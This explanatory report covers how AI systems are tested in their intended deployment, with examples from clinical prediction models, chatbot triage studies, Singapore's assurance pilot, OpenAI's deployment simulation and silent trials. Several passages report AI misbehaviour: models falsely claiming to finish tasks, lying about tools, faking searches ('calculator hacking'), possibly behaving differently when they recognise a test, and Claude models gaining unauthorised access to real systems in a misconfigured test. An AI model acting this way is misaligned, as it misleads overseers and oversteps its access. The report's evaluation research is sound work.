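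| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death, for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The sepsis tool has the clearest shortfall. All 11 outside results fell below Epic's range. Nine came from hospitals in a single network and ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. But Wong and colleagues measured 0.84 for the same version at one of their sites, so differences in how researchers define and time sepsis probably explain some of the gap.

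The evidence for the readmission tool's shortfall is weaker. Patel and colleagues count it among three tools for which Epic's confidence interval lies entirely above theirs, but the printed intervals share an endpoint at 0.73.

The end-of-life comparison is also partly unfair to Epic. The average from outside studies combines a study of 215,731 older adults, where the tool scored 0.82, with two small studies of cancer patients, where it scored 0.73 and 0.71. Ranking patients by risk is harder when nearly all of them are very ill. Still, the score of 0.82 among older adults is well below 0.89.

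Epic's figure for the deterioration tool nearly matched the average result, but it was not accurate for every hospital. One study found results from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals. The lowest result in the table, 0.63, came from a group of 500 patients with COVID-19.

The readmission tool also performed poorly for some patients. Among 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, its AUROC was 0.51, little better than chance. A clinic could not have predicted this from Epic's overall figure of 0.73.

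As in Wong's study, thresholds did not transfer well. With the end-of-life tool's threshold set to 45, sensitivity was 63% and specificity 70% in patients with metastatic cancer. In the general population of older adults, the same threshold gave a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 98%.

Patel and colleagues emphasise *I*², the share of the variation between results that chance alone doesn't explain. It was at least 93% for all five tools, but it doesn't measure how large the differences are. When each study has tens of thousands of patients, chance explains very little of the variation, so even small differences between hospitals produce a high *I*². The ranges in the table are more useful to a hospital.

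Other evidence suggests that general scores can predict local performance. Duke Health developed a different sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department visits at another health system, Summa Health. AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites, so a hospital that relied on the model's general reputation would have been right about how well it ranks patients.

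But Sepsis Watch had an easier task than Epic's alarm. All the patients were in emergency departments, where Epic's alarm probably also does best, and all four sites belonged to one health system. Despite the high AUROC, most alarms were wrong. A measure that roughly averages the positive predictive value over all thresholds was only 0.177 to 0.252. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, describes such consistent results across health systems as uncommon.

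### Exam scores and real users

All of these tools work without a conversation, but chatbots depend on what people tell them. The best evidence on how much that matters is the randomised study by Bean and colleagues, described in the previous section, in which people using the models named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone.

The participants also had to choose the right level of care on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases and people using them in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as people without an assigned model. The models alone were much less accurate at this task, and adding a user lowered accuracy by less.

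A buyer would also want to know whether the ranking of the models survived. These are the shares of cases in which each one mentioned a relevant condition:

| Model | Given the full written case | In conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ went from last place to first. The conversation figures have margins of error of about six points, so it may not be the best of the three with users. But Llama 3's eight-point lead had disappeared, and someone who chose it for that lead would have gained nothing.

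Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted the results with people. They picked 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions and found almost no correlation, across models and scenarios, between the models' exam accuracy and how well people did. The exam scores were imprecise because some conditions had few questions, with only six for tinnitus and ten for a type of brain bleed. That imprecision would weaken any correlation, but it would not explain why exam scores were sometimes much higher than people's results.

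Simulated patients did a little better as predictors. When choosing the level of care, a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated patients was only 2 to 3 points easier for real people. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real results. The simulated patients were also too consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

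Real conversations varied much more. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes another participant, who mentioned severe stomach pain but not its location or frequency. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

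These results are strong evidence against relying on exam scores, but weaker evidence for testing every deployment separately. All three models did worse with users, and the participants came from across the UK, so a single general test with real users might have found the same problem for every deployment.

### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. Several newer studies test parts of the problem.

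OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its answers to 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. The test involved no users who might have left out information, so the result suggests that a newer product can still fail even without the difficulties users add.

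OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use. A spokesperson said people are meant to give the chatbot more context through follow-up questions, but the test asked for a single response (Advisory Board, 2026).

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives this objection some support. Its experiments used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy rose from 63.6% in the exam-style format to 70.1% when the models received messages like those a patient might write and could answer freely. In one case, GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct answers in 25 to 25 in 25 when it no longer had to choose a letter.

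A failure on a general test may therefore be as misleading as a success. But the new test has weaknesses too, because researchers wrote the messages and two of the models being tested also judged the free-text answers. With an average accuracy of 70.1%, many recommendations were still wrong.

A model's performance can also vary with the stage of the work. A Boston hospital group tested 21 models on 29 published cases, revealing information gradually, as a doctor would receive it. All reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. But Mass General Brigham's *ai chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* reports that every model failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses, which doctors need before test results arrive. A benchmark that scores only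 the final diagnosis would be a poor guide for a clinic that wants help at the start of a case.

Results from real emergency cases were more encouraging. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model identified the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases at an early stage, compared with 50% to 55% for physicians. In this case, the model did well on both medical benchmarks and actual patients. An outside expert quoted in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) said the model might be ready for real use, but that how to fit it into clinical work so that care improves was still an open question.

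Surprisingly, o1 did very well at listing possible diagnoses and newer models did very badly. The Boston evaluators may have been stricter, since they graded the whole list, while the emergency study accepted answers that were close.

In the emergency study, the model read a written profile of each patient, so someone had already asked the questions and recorded the answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study in which doctors who had read the referral letter and taken the patient's history already had the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A model that receives a good history may therefore have most of what it needs, so o1's result is better evidence for a tool that doctors use than for one that patients use alone.

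Some tests are now so easy that they don't distinguish between systems. In May 2026, five public chatbots answered patients' questions about blood vessel disease and surgery, and 107 of the 110 answers received the top score for agreement with medical guidelines. None met the criteria for high clinical risk, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be nearly 3%. The answers were hard to read, which the guideline score didn't measure. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* warns against extending the results to other languages, regions or levels of health literacy.

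Better chatbot design may fix part of the problem with users. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) built a chatbot that asks for missing details before it answers. In a randomised, blinded comparison, participants rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. The researchers didn't measure whether people reached the right conclusion, which matters because people in Bean's study were often shown the right answer and didn't use it.

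### Twenty-eight failures

Most of the evidence so far is medical, but *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which a system did well on its usual measure but disappointed in use. The paper concludes that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic.

The list of cases can't support that conclusion. Every case is a failure, and Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they chose them, so the list doesn't show how often good scores lead to good results. A laboratory that recorded only its incompatible crossmatches would have the same problem. The paper also gives the number of cases as 25 in one place and 24 in another.

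Some of the entries are weak. The paper is about generative AI, but the list includes heart monitor alarms, a tenant-screening score and a tool that predicts reoffending. The entry on AI summaries offers only a plausible argument that they harm memory. The entry on Epic's first sepsis model describes its performance in outside testing as "high or reasonable", but the main text says the model missed 67% of cases, and Patel and colleagues give the AUROC from that study as 0.63.

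The list is more useful as a collection of failures, many of which have little to do with the site. In one study, about 40% of the programs that the coding assistant Copilot wrote had a known type of security flaw. A legal research tool gave false information in response to 33% of queries. Another system used healthcare costs to estimate how ill patients were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Each of these systems would probably go wrong at most sites, and a better general test could find the fault once for all those sites.

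In a few cases, performance does depend on the site. IBM's Watson for Oncology learned from a small number of invented cases and one institution's treatment preferences, and clinicians elsewhere reportedly called some of its recommendations unsafe. Some systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had learned to recognise where an image came from instead of signs of disease. Such a system can score well on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and the fault may appear only when another hospital tries it.

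## How can an AI system be tested in its deployment before release?

A deployer can test a system on labelled local records, replay recent inputs through it, build a simulated environment for it, run it silently on live inputs, or release it to a small group. The later methods are closer to real use and can reveal more, but they generally expose more people to the system's mistakes.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it can't show | Who could be harmed |
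|---|---|---|---|
| Test set from local records | Past inputs and their correct answers | Recent changes at the site, or what people do with the answers | People in the records, if their data leak |
| Replay of past inputs | The conversation up to one user message | How users would respond to the new system | Past users, if their conversations leak |
| Simulated environment | The contents and rules of the simulation | Anything the simulation leaves out | Nobody, as long as the system can't reach live systems |
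| Silent mode | Staff decisions, which the system can't influence | What happens when people act on the outputs | Patients who would have benefited from a warning that nobody saw |
| Limited release | The size of the group and its safeguards | Rare or slow harms, and effects on other users | The users and patients in the group |

### Deciding what to test

None of these methods is much use until someone has decided what counts as a failure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to decide this before choosing any test.

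In context specification, a team first gathers facts about the site: who will use the system, who will be affected, how the work flows and what limits it. The team then interviews people, runs workshops or surveys, and reads policies and logs. A language model can summarise the documents, but Holmes and colleagues expect that the team will usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking to staff. On the invented cardiology ward, any of the doctors could explain that "MS" means mitral stenosis, even though there may be no policy that defines it.

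Next, the team groups these concerns into constructs, which are properties defined clearly enough to measure. For each construct, the team describes how the system could plausibly cause the outcome and what evidence would reveal it. The result is a document called a Context Brief, which separates questions the team can answer by examining the system's outputs from those that require watching people at work.

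The worked example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. One manager's question, whether the tool saves time or creates rework, becomes the construct "productivity". A concern that staff will lose skills becomes "over-reliance". The brief also describes a possible mechanism, in which recruiters under time pressure look mainly at the applicants at the top of the list. Testing the ranking on past applications could not measure that effect, so someone would have to observe recruiters using the tool.

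This is a bit like asking a transfusion patient about earlier transfusions and pregnancies before choosing which tests to run. But Holmes and colleagues report no evaluation based on the rail operator's brief, so it is unclear whether the process finds more faults than a short conversation with the staff would. The example also stops at fairly general labels. This is deliberate, because the brief is meant to guide the choice of measures rather than supply them, but it leaves much of the difficult work until after the brief is written.

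### Local records and the Singapore pilot

The simplest deployment-specific test uses past inputs from the site. Experts write the correct answer for each one, and the tester compares the system's answers with theirs.

Singapore has organised tests of this kind. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the tester had to be an outside party and test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

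One of the 17 was Changi General Hospital, which had built a tool to summarise reports on colonoscopies and the tissue samples taken during them. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe evaluated it. The tool uses a version of the language model Claude to extract eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps. It then recommends when the patient should return, based on US guidelines. The hospital wanted to know whether the summaries were accurate and whether it could trust an automated score enough to stop checking every summary by hand.

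The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, with correct answers from its experts. SoftServe wrote scripts that compared the tool's eight facts with the experts' facts, and its recommendation with theirs. Another script applied the guidelines to the extracted facts to check whether the tool's recommendation followed from them. The work took the two teams about 30 hours, and running the model cost very little.

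The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe reported that the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation even though it had extracted a fact incorrectly. A test that scored only recommendations would have missed these errors. Suppose a guideline calls for an early return if the patient has either many polyps or a large one. A tool that misreads the size of a large polyp will still give the right advice to a patient who also has many, but the same mistake could delay the next examination of a patient with only one.

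The teams also concluded that extracting one fact at a time was more accurate than extracting all eight at once. This is harder to assess because SoftServe seems to have prepared the reference answers with the one-at-a-time method, so that method's results would naturally match them.

The test also differed slightly from the deployed system because the hospital changed the tool's prompt to put the facts in a structured format, which made them easier to compare. The change was probably harmless, but small format changes have changed scores in other experiments, so it would be worth checking a few reports with the original prompt. Both teams thought that 100 reports were too few to cover the variety in the hospital's documents.

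In the pilot, testers rarely used standard benchmark data, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. AI Verify Foundation reports that they mostly used data specific to the application and had people or other language models judge the answers. Resaro, one of the testing firms, found that the same model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on the prompt's structure and the subject matter. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), which covers a test of a public health chatbot, lists the inadequacy of fixed test sets as a challenge.

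The pilot shows that outside testers can do this work on ordinary business applications, in the Changi case within about a week of one person's time. It provides little evidence on how often such tests find something that a benchmark would have missed. The participants volunteered, many of the detailed results are confidential, and the testing firms have a commercial interest in concluding that custom tests are necessary. AI Verify Foundation notes that 16 of the 17 applications were already live when tested, although seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group.

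Singapore has since made the scheme permanent. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) dates the successor programme's launch to 7 July 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. One was a voice chatbot for training medical students, and AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that fixing one problem sometimes caused another. A team that repairs a fault should therefore rerun the tests the system had already passed.

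Testing on old records can also overestimate how well a system will perform. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which models for predicting lung complications performed substantially worse on later patients from the same institutions.

### Replaying recent conversations

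Replay uses recent inputs, and usually far more of them, because nobody has to write a correct answer for each one. The most detailed example comes from OpenAI, which calls its method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
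2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for an automated grader, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The method keeps the user's words fixed, so it can't show how the user would have replied to the new model, or how people's habits change once they have a more capable one. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments but found that this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

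The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

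Deployment simulation is therefore specific to a product, not to each customer. A hospital that used GPT-5.4 through the API would have contributed nothing to the sample, and a clinic whose doctors used ordinary ChatGPT would have contributed only a tiny part of it. The closest equivalent in transplantation is a kidney patient's virtual panel reactivity, which doesn't indicate whether a particular donor is suitable. A hospital could follow the same five steps with its own recent inputs, although it would have far fewer of them.

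### How accurate were OpenAI's forecasts?

The main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the figures for comparison, both of which had favoured its own method.

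Here are five of the 20 forecasts, including the best and the worst:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. This behavior was forecast to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

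Such large errors were unusual. Across three releases, half of the forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The simulation did best at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual adversarial test, a set of real prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, compared with 7 for the adversarial prompts. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the adversarial prompts in 16.

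The adversarial prompts did badly partly because of one category, extremist content. Every model had a 0% failure rate on those prompts, so they couldn't indicate a direction, which accounts for three of the six misses. Without that category, the adversarial prompts were right 7 times out of 10, compared with 9 out of 10 for the other method, a much smaller gap. The team also made the forecasts for two of the three releases retrospectively.

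The simulation found it harder to beat a simpler forecast, which assumes that every kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the old one. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right, and three categories had the largest effect on the average. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, but it lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts and also did worse on calculator hacking.

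Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes "no change" a good guess. The simulation was closer than that guess in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

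In six of nine categories, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's actual rates of harmful content more accurately than estimates from adversarial prompts did (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts made before the release, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

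The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success, finding calculator hacking in a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release, where the behaviour first appeared. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when they ran the audit. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests to look for rare and severe failures.

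### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. For each category, this splits the error into two factors:

forecast / actual = (forecast / own replay) × (own replay / actual)

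The forecast comes from GPT-5.2's conversations, and "own replay" comes from GPT-5.4's. The first factor therefore measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second the effect of the test environment. The two errors can partly cancel if one makes the forecast too high and the other too low.

Differences between the test environment and the live one caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's. They have since corrected this.

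OpenAI built both the model and the product but still failed to recreate the product closely enough. A hospital that replays its own notes through a plain copy of the model, without the deployed prompts and tools, could easily do worse.

The simulated conversations seem to have been realistic enough. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked to classify conversations as tests or real use, called 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones tests. For standard evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. This makes it less likely that a model behaves well in the simulation only because it has recognised a test. But the comparison somewhat favoured the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new one might notice the difference.

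Because outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. With WildChat, testers could predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That may be enough for a rough warning, but a hospital's own recent inputs would probably predict a model's behavior there better than old public chatbot conversations would.

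### Simulated environments

Replay gets harder when a system can act. An AI agent may search files, run programs or send messages, and each step depends on the result of the one before. If the tester connects the agent to live systems, the test could delete a record or contact a patient. FDA advises validating electronic crossmatch software in a partition separate from live patient records, which guards against a similar danger.

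The alternative is to simulate whatever the system interacts with. For a chatbot, this may mean only the users. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes tests of Changi Airport's visitor chatbot, AskMax, in the Singapore pilot. One testing firm generated synthetic questions, and another searched automatically for prompts that would make the chatbot misbehave. Testing with simulated users is cheap and harms no one, but in Bean's experiment simulated patients did better with chatbots than real people did.

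For agents, the tester also has to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had originally done each task, and GPT-5.5 took over for the final part. Whenever GPT-5.5 called a tool, another language model produced the tool's response.

Without further information, the simulated responses were not very convincing. The team then gave the simulator four aids:

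- the record of what had happened in the original task
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The test of realism required a judge based on GPT-5.4 to pick the real ending to a task when given one real and one simulated ending. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

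The result is impressive, but the simulator ran on GPT-5.4 too, so a different judge might notice signs that this one missed. It is more useful to check whether a model misbehaves as often in the simulation as in real use. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks, the rates were similar. The simulation also suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't report whether it did.

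A hospital could build something similar from a copy of its record system. The copy would have to include the system's faults, such as missing results and services that time out. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulation in which every tool works might make an agent look safer than it is.

### Silent mode

In silent mode, also called shadow mode, the system runs on live inputs but its outputs don't reach the people doing the work. This tests parts of the deployment that replay may leave out, such as the connection to the record system and late or incomplete data. A hospital can also count the alarms its staff would have to answer.

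Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested the same system on past records, then silently, and then with users. Immune checkpoint inhibitors, a group of cancer drugs, cause immune side effects in up to 40% of patients, and doctors often record these only in free text. The system searches clinical notes for six of these side effects, including inflammation of the heart and lungs. At the stages most prone to error, it runs a language model three times and uses another run to settle any disagreement.

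The team measured accuracy with *F*₁, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

*F*₁ = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

On 263 past notes from the same health system, the average *F*₁ for detecting a current side effect was 0.92. The system then ran silently on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, and *F*₁ was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The figures from the silent run also include two other labels, for the suspected cause and the doctor's certainty, but those had scored at least 0.92 on the past notes, so they don't explain the drop.

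A hospital that stopped after the first test would have greatly overestimated how well the system would perform, even though that test used the hospital's own records. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to new note templates, different writing habits and a wider range of patients.

Part of the fall may reflect how common the side effects were. Suppose a hypothetical system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the tester averages *F*₁ over notes with and without the side effect, as the team did for its past records. If 30% of notes describe the side effect, the average is 0.92. If only 5% do, it is 0.80, although the system reads each kind of note as well as before. A change in case mix could therefore account for much of a drop this size.

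A second silent trial, described in *From prediction to practice*, found a smaller decline. The model predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment, and its AUROC fell from 0.65 in validation to 0.61 in the silent trial, which covered 5,882 appointments over 13 months. The model's most useful predictor had been the lack of a recorded reason for the appointment. Staff left the reason out for roughly 13% to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but for only 5% to 6% by the time the hospital began acting on the predictions.

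Silent trials are not always this informative. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what the site's clinicians had established about the patients. Few discussed how staff would work with the system. There are no formal guidelines for such trials, but Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the researchers are developing some.

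Silent mode protects patients from the system's mistakes. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, on a British trial of software that looks for signs of lung cancer, notes that hiding the outputs from radiologists also removed the risk that they would trust the software too much. But because the outputs were reviewed only afterwards, nobody would have known at the time if the software had correctly flagged a tumour that a radiologist missed. The patient would have been no worse off than without the software, but a hospital should probably decide in advance what to do about such findings.

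Heddle's team could see whether incompatible units did any harm because the patients had received them. But in a silent AI trial, nobody acts on the outputs, so the hospital can learn whether a warning was correct but not whether acting on it would have helped.

### Limited release

Before relying on an AI system for patient care, a hospital can have its staff try it on old cases. Gallifant and colleagues did this with 17 research staff, who labelled 20 past notes, some with the system's help and some without, in a random order. With the system's help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the share of notes with all six current severity grades correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%.

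The staff also agreed with each other much more when the system helped them. On one of the two sets of notes, agreement on severity rose from 0.22 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. People who all copy the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong, so this rise is less reassuring than it looks. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not separate better consistency from complacency.

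A limited release lets a small group use the system in real work. SingHealth's *SGH-grown PEACH keeps patients safe* describes a chatbot that doctors at Singapore General Hospital used in more than 270 patient assessments in early 2025. They used it mainly for complex cases. A silent trial could not have revealed this pattern because it has no users to decide when to consult the system. The doctors rated the chatbot's safety 4.94 out of 5, and it saved nearly six minutes of documentation per patient. The ratings are weaker evidence than the time savings, since a doctor who hasn't noticed an error will rate the chatbot as safe. Even if none of the 270 assessments had contained a dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could still be about 1 in 90.

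Like the Austrian 20 ml test, a limited release reduces damage by starting small but can miss slower harms. For example, a trial of a few weeks might end before staff stop checking the system's work.

Limited release is also the first stage at which the system can change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose an alarm correctly predicts sepsis, a nurse gives antibiotics early, and the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis. The alarm then looks false in the records. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* therefore recommends measuring whether the whole workflow improves outcomes, ideally in a randomised comparison. A hospital could switch the alarm on in half of its wards, chosen at random, and compare deaths and antibiotic use with the other half.

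## What can make a deployment-specific test give the wrong answer?

A test run in the intended deployment can still give the wrong answer if the system tested differs from the one released, if the test often misses faults, or if it covers too few cases. Unlike red cells in a crossmatch, a language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

### The wrong sample

"Wrong blood in tube" means the name on a blood sample doesn't match the person it came from. Someone either takes blood from the wrong patient and labels the tube for the intended one, or takes it from the right patient and labels the tube with another patient's details. *Near Miss* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, 2026) reports 992 of these errors submitted to the UK scheme SHOT in 2025, the most in any year. *Near Miss (NM) Reporting* (Hughes and Poles, 2026) gives 776 for 2016. Some of the rise may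 come from better reporting, and these counts can't be turned into an error rate without the number of samples taken.

Suppose a nurse draws blood from a group A patient and labels the tube with the name of a group O patient. The laboratory types the sample as A, picks a group A unit and crossmatches it against the same sample. The compatible result is correct for the person whose blood is in the tube. But the group O patient has anti-A and could die from the transfusion. In the notation from the first section, the laboratory has checked *U* against the wrong person's *R*.

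Rosa and colleagues knew both blood groups for 719 of the 2025 errors. In 336 of these (46.7%), the patient could have received ABO-incompatible red cells. The largest category was 144 group O patients who might have received group A units.

A crossmatch can catch the mistake if the laboratory chose the unit using an earlier, correct blood group, because the new sample will often react with that unit. But the laboratory usually notices first that the new blood group conflicts with the old record. Laboratories and clinical staff caught 804 of the 992 errors during testing or authorisation of the results. The 49 found after testing had typically got through because the two people had the same blood group or because the laboratory had no earlier record of the patient.

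Many same-group errors probably go undetected. Judging by the blood groups in the 2025 reports, about a third of random mix-ups should involve two people of the same group, but only about a fifth of the reported ones did. That would imply perhaps 200 unreported errors. These errors can't cause an ABO mismatch, but the patient's antibody screen was still done on someone else's blood.

*Wrong blood in tube error*, an international study of 331 errors at 36 centres, found that pre-transfusion testing caught 191 of them, including 38 through a second sample. Hughes and Poles report that second samples have revealed errors made years earlier. An old error can be dangerous because it makes the record wrong. According to *Improving transfusion safety* in The Biomedical Scientist, one of the ABO-incompatible red cell transfusions in SHOT's 2022 data resulted from a sample mislabelled in the past.

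Few of these errors end in a transfusion. Narayan, Hughes and Poles (2026), in *Headline Data*, report 37 ABO-incompatible red cell transfusions in the UK from 2016 to 2025, and 2,949 near misses that could have led to one. They cite a rate of 0.28 per 100,000 units. Of the 44 such transfusions since 2015, three ended in death and 12 in serious harm. At these rates, identification and selection errors kill or seriously harm about one patient per million units. That is close to the estimated rate of haemolytic reactions that an antiglobulin crossmatch could prevent after a negative screen.

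Only three of the 44 errors were laboratory errors. Most happened after the laboratory had finished its work, with the main error in collecting the unit from storage in 17 cases and in giving it to the patient in 20. Many of these patients presumably received a unit that the laboratory had correctly tested for someone else, which no crossmatch can prevent. Germany requires an antiglobulin crossmatch for everyone and still has a rate of 0.71 per 100,000, although countries may differ in how completely they report these errors.

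### The wrong system

If the analogy to AI holds, a deployer can make the same two mistakes. It can test a system other than the one it plans to release, or test the right system and then release a different one.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes tests that gave its Claude models the wrong tools. An outside partner had built the tests, which were meant to examine a model that could not reach anyone. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

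Testers sometimes deliberately use a different version of a system from the one that will be deployed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before release. For its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it used a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards turned off, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This is a sensible way to find out what the model might do if its safeguards failed, but a hospital can't treat the results as failure rates for the product it buys.

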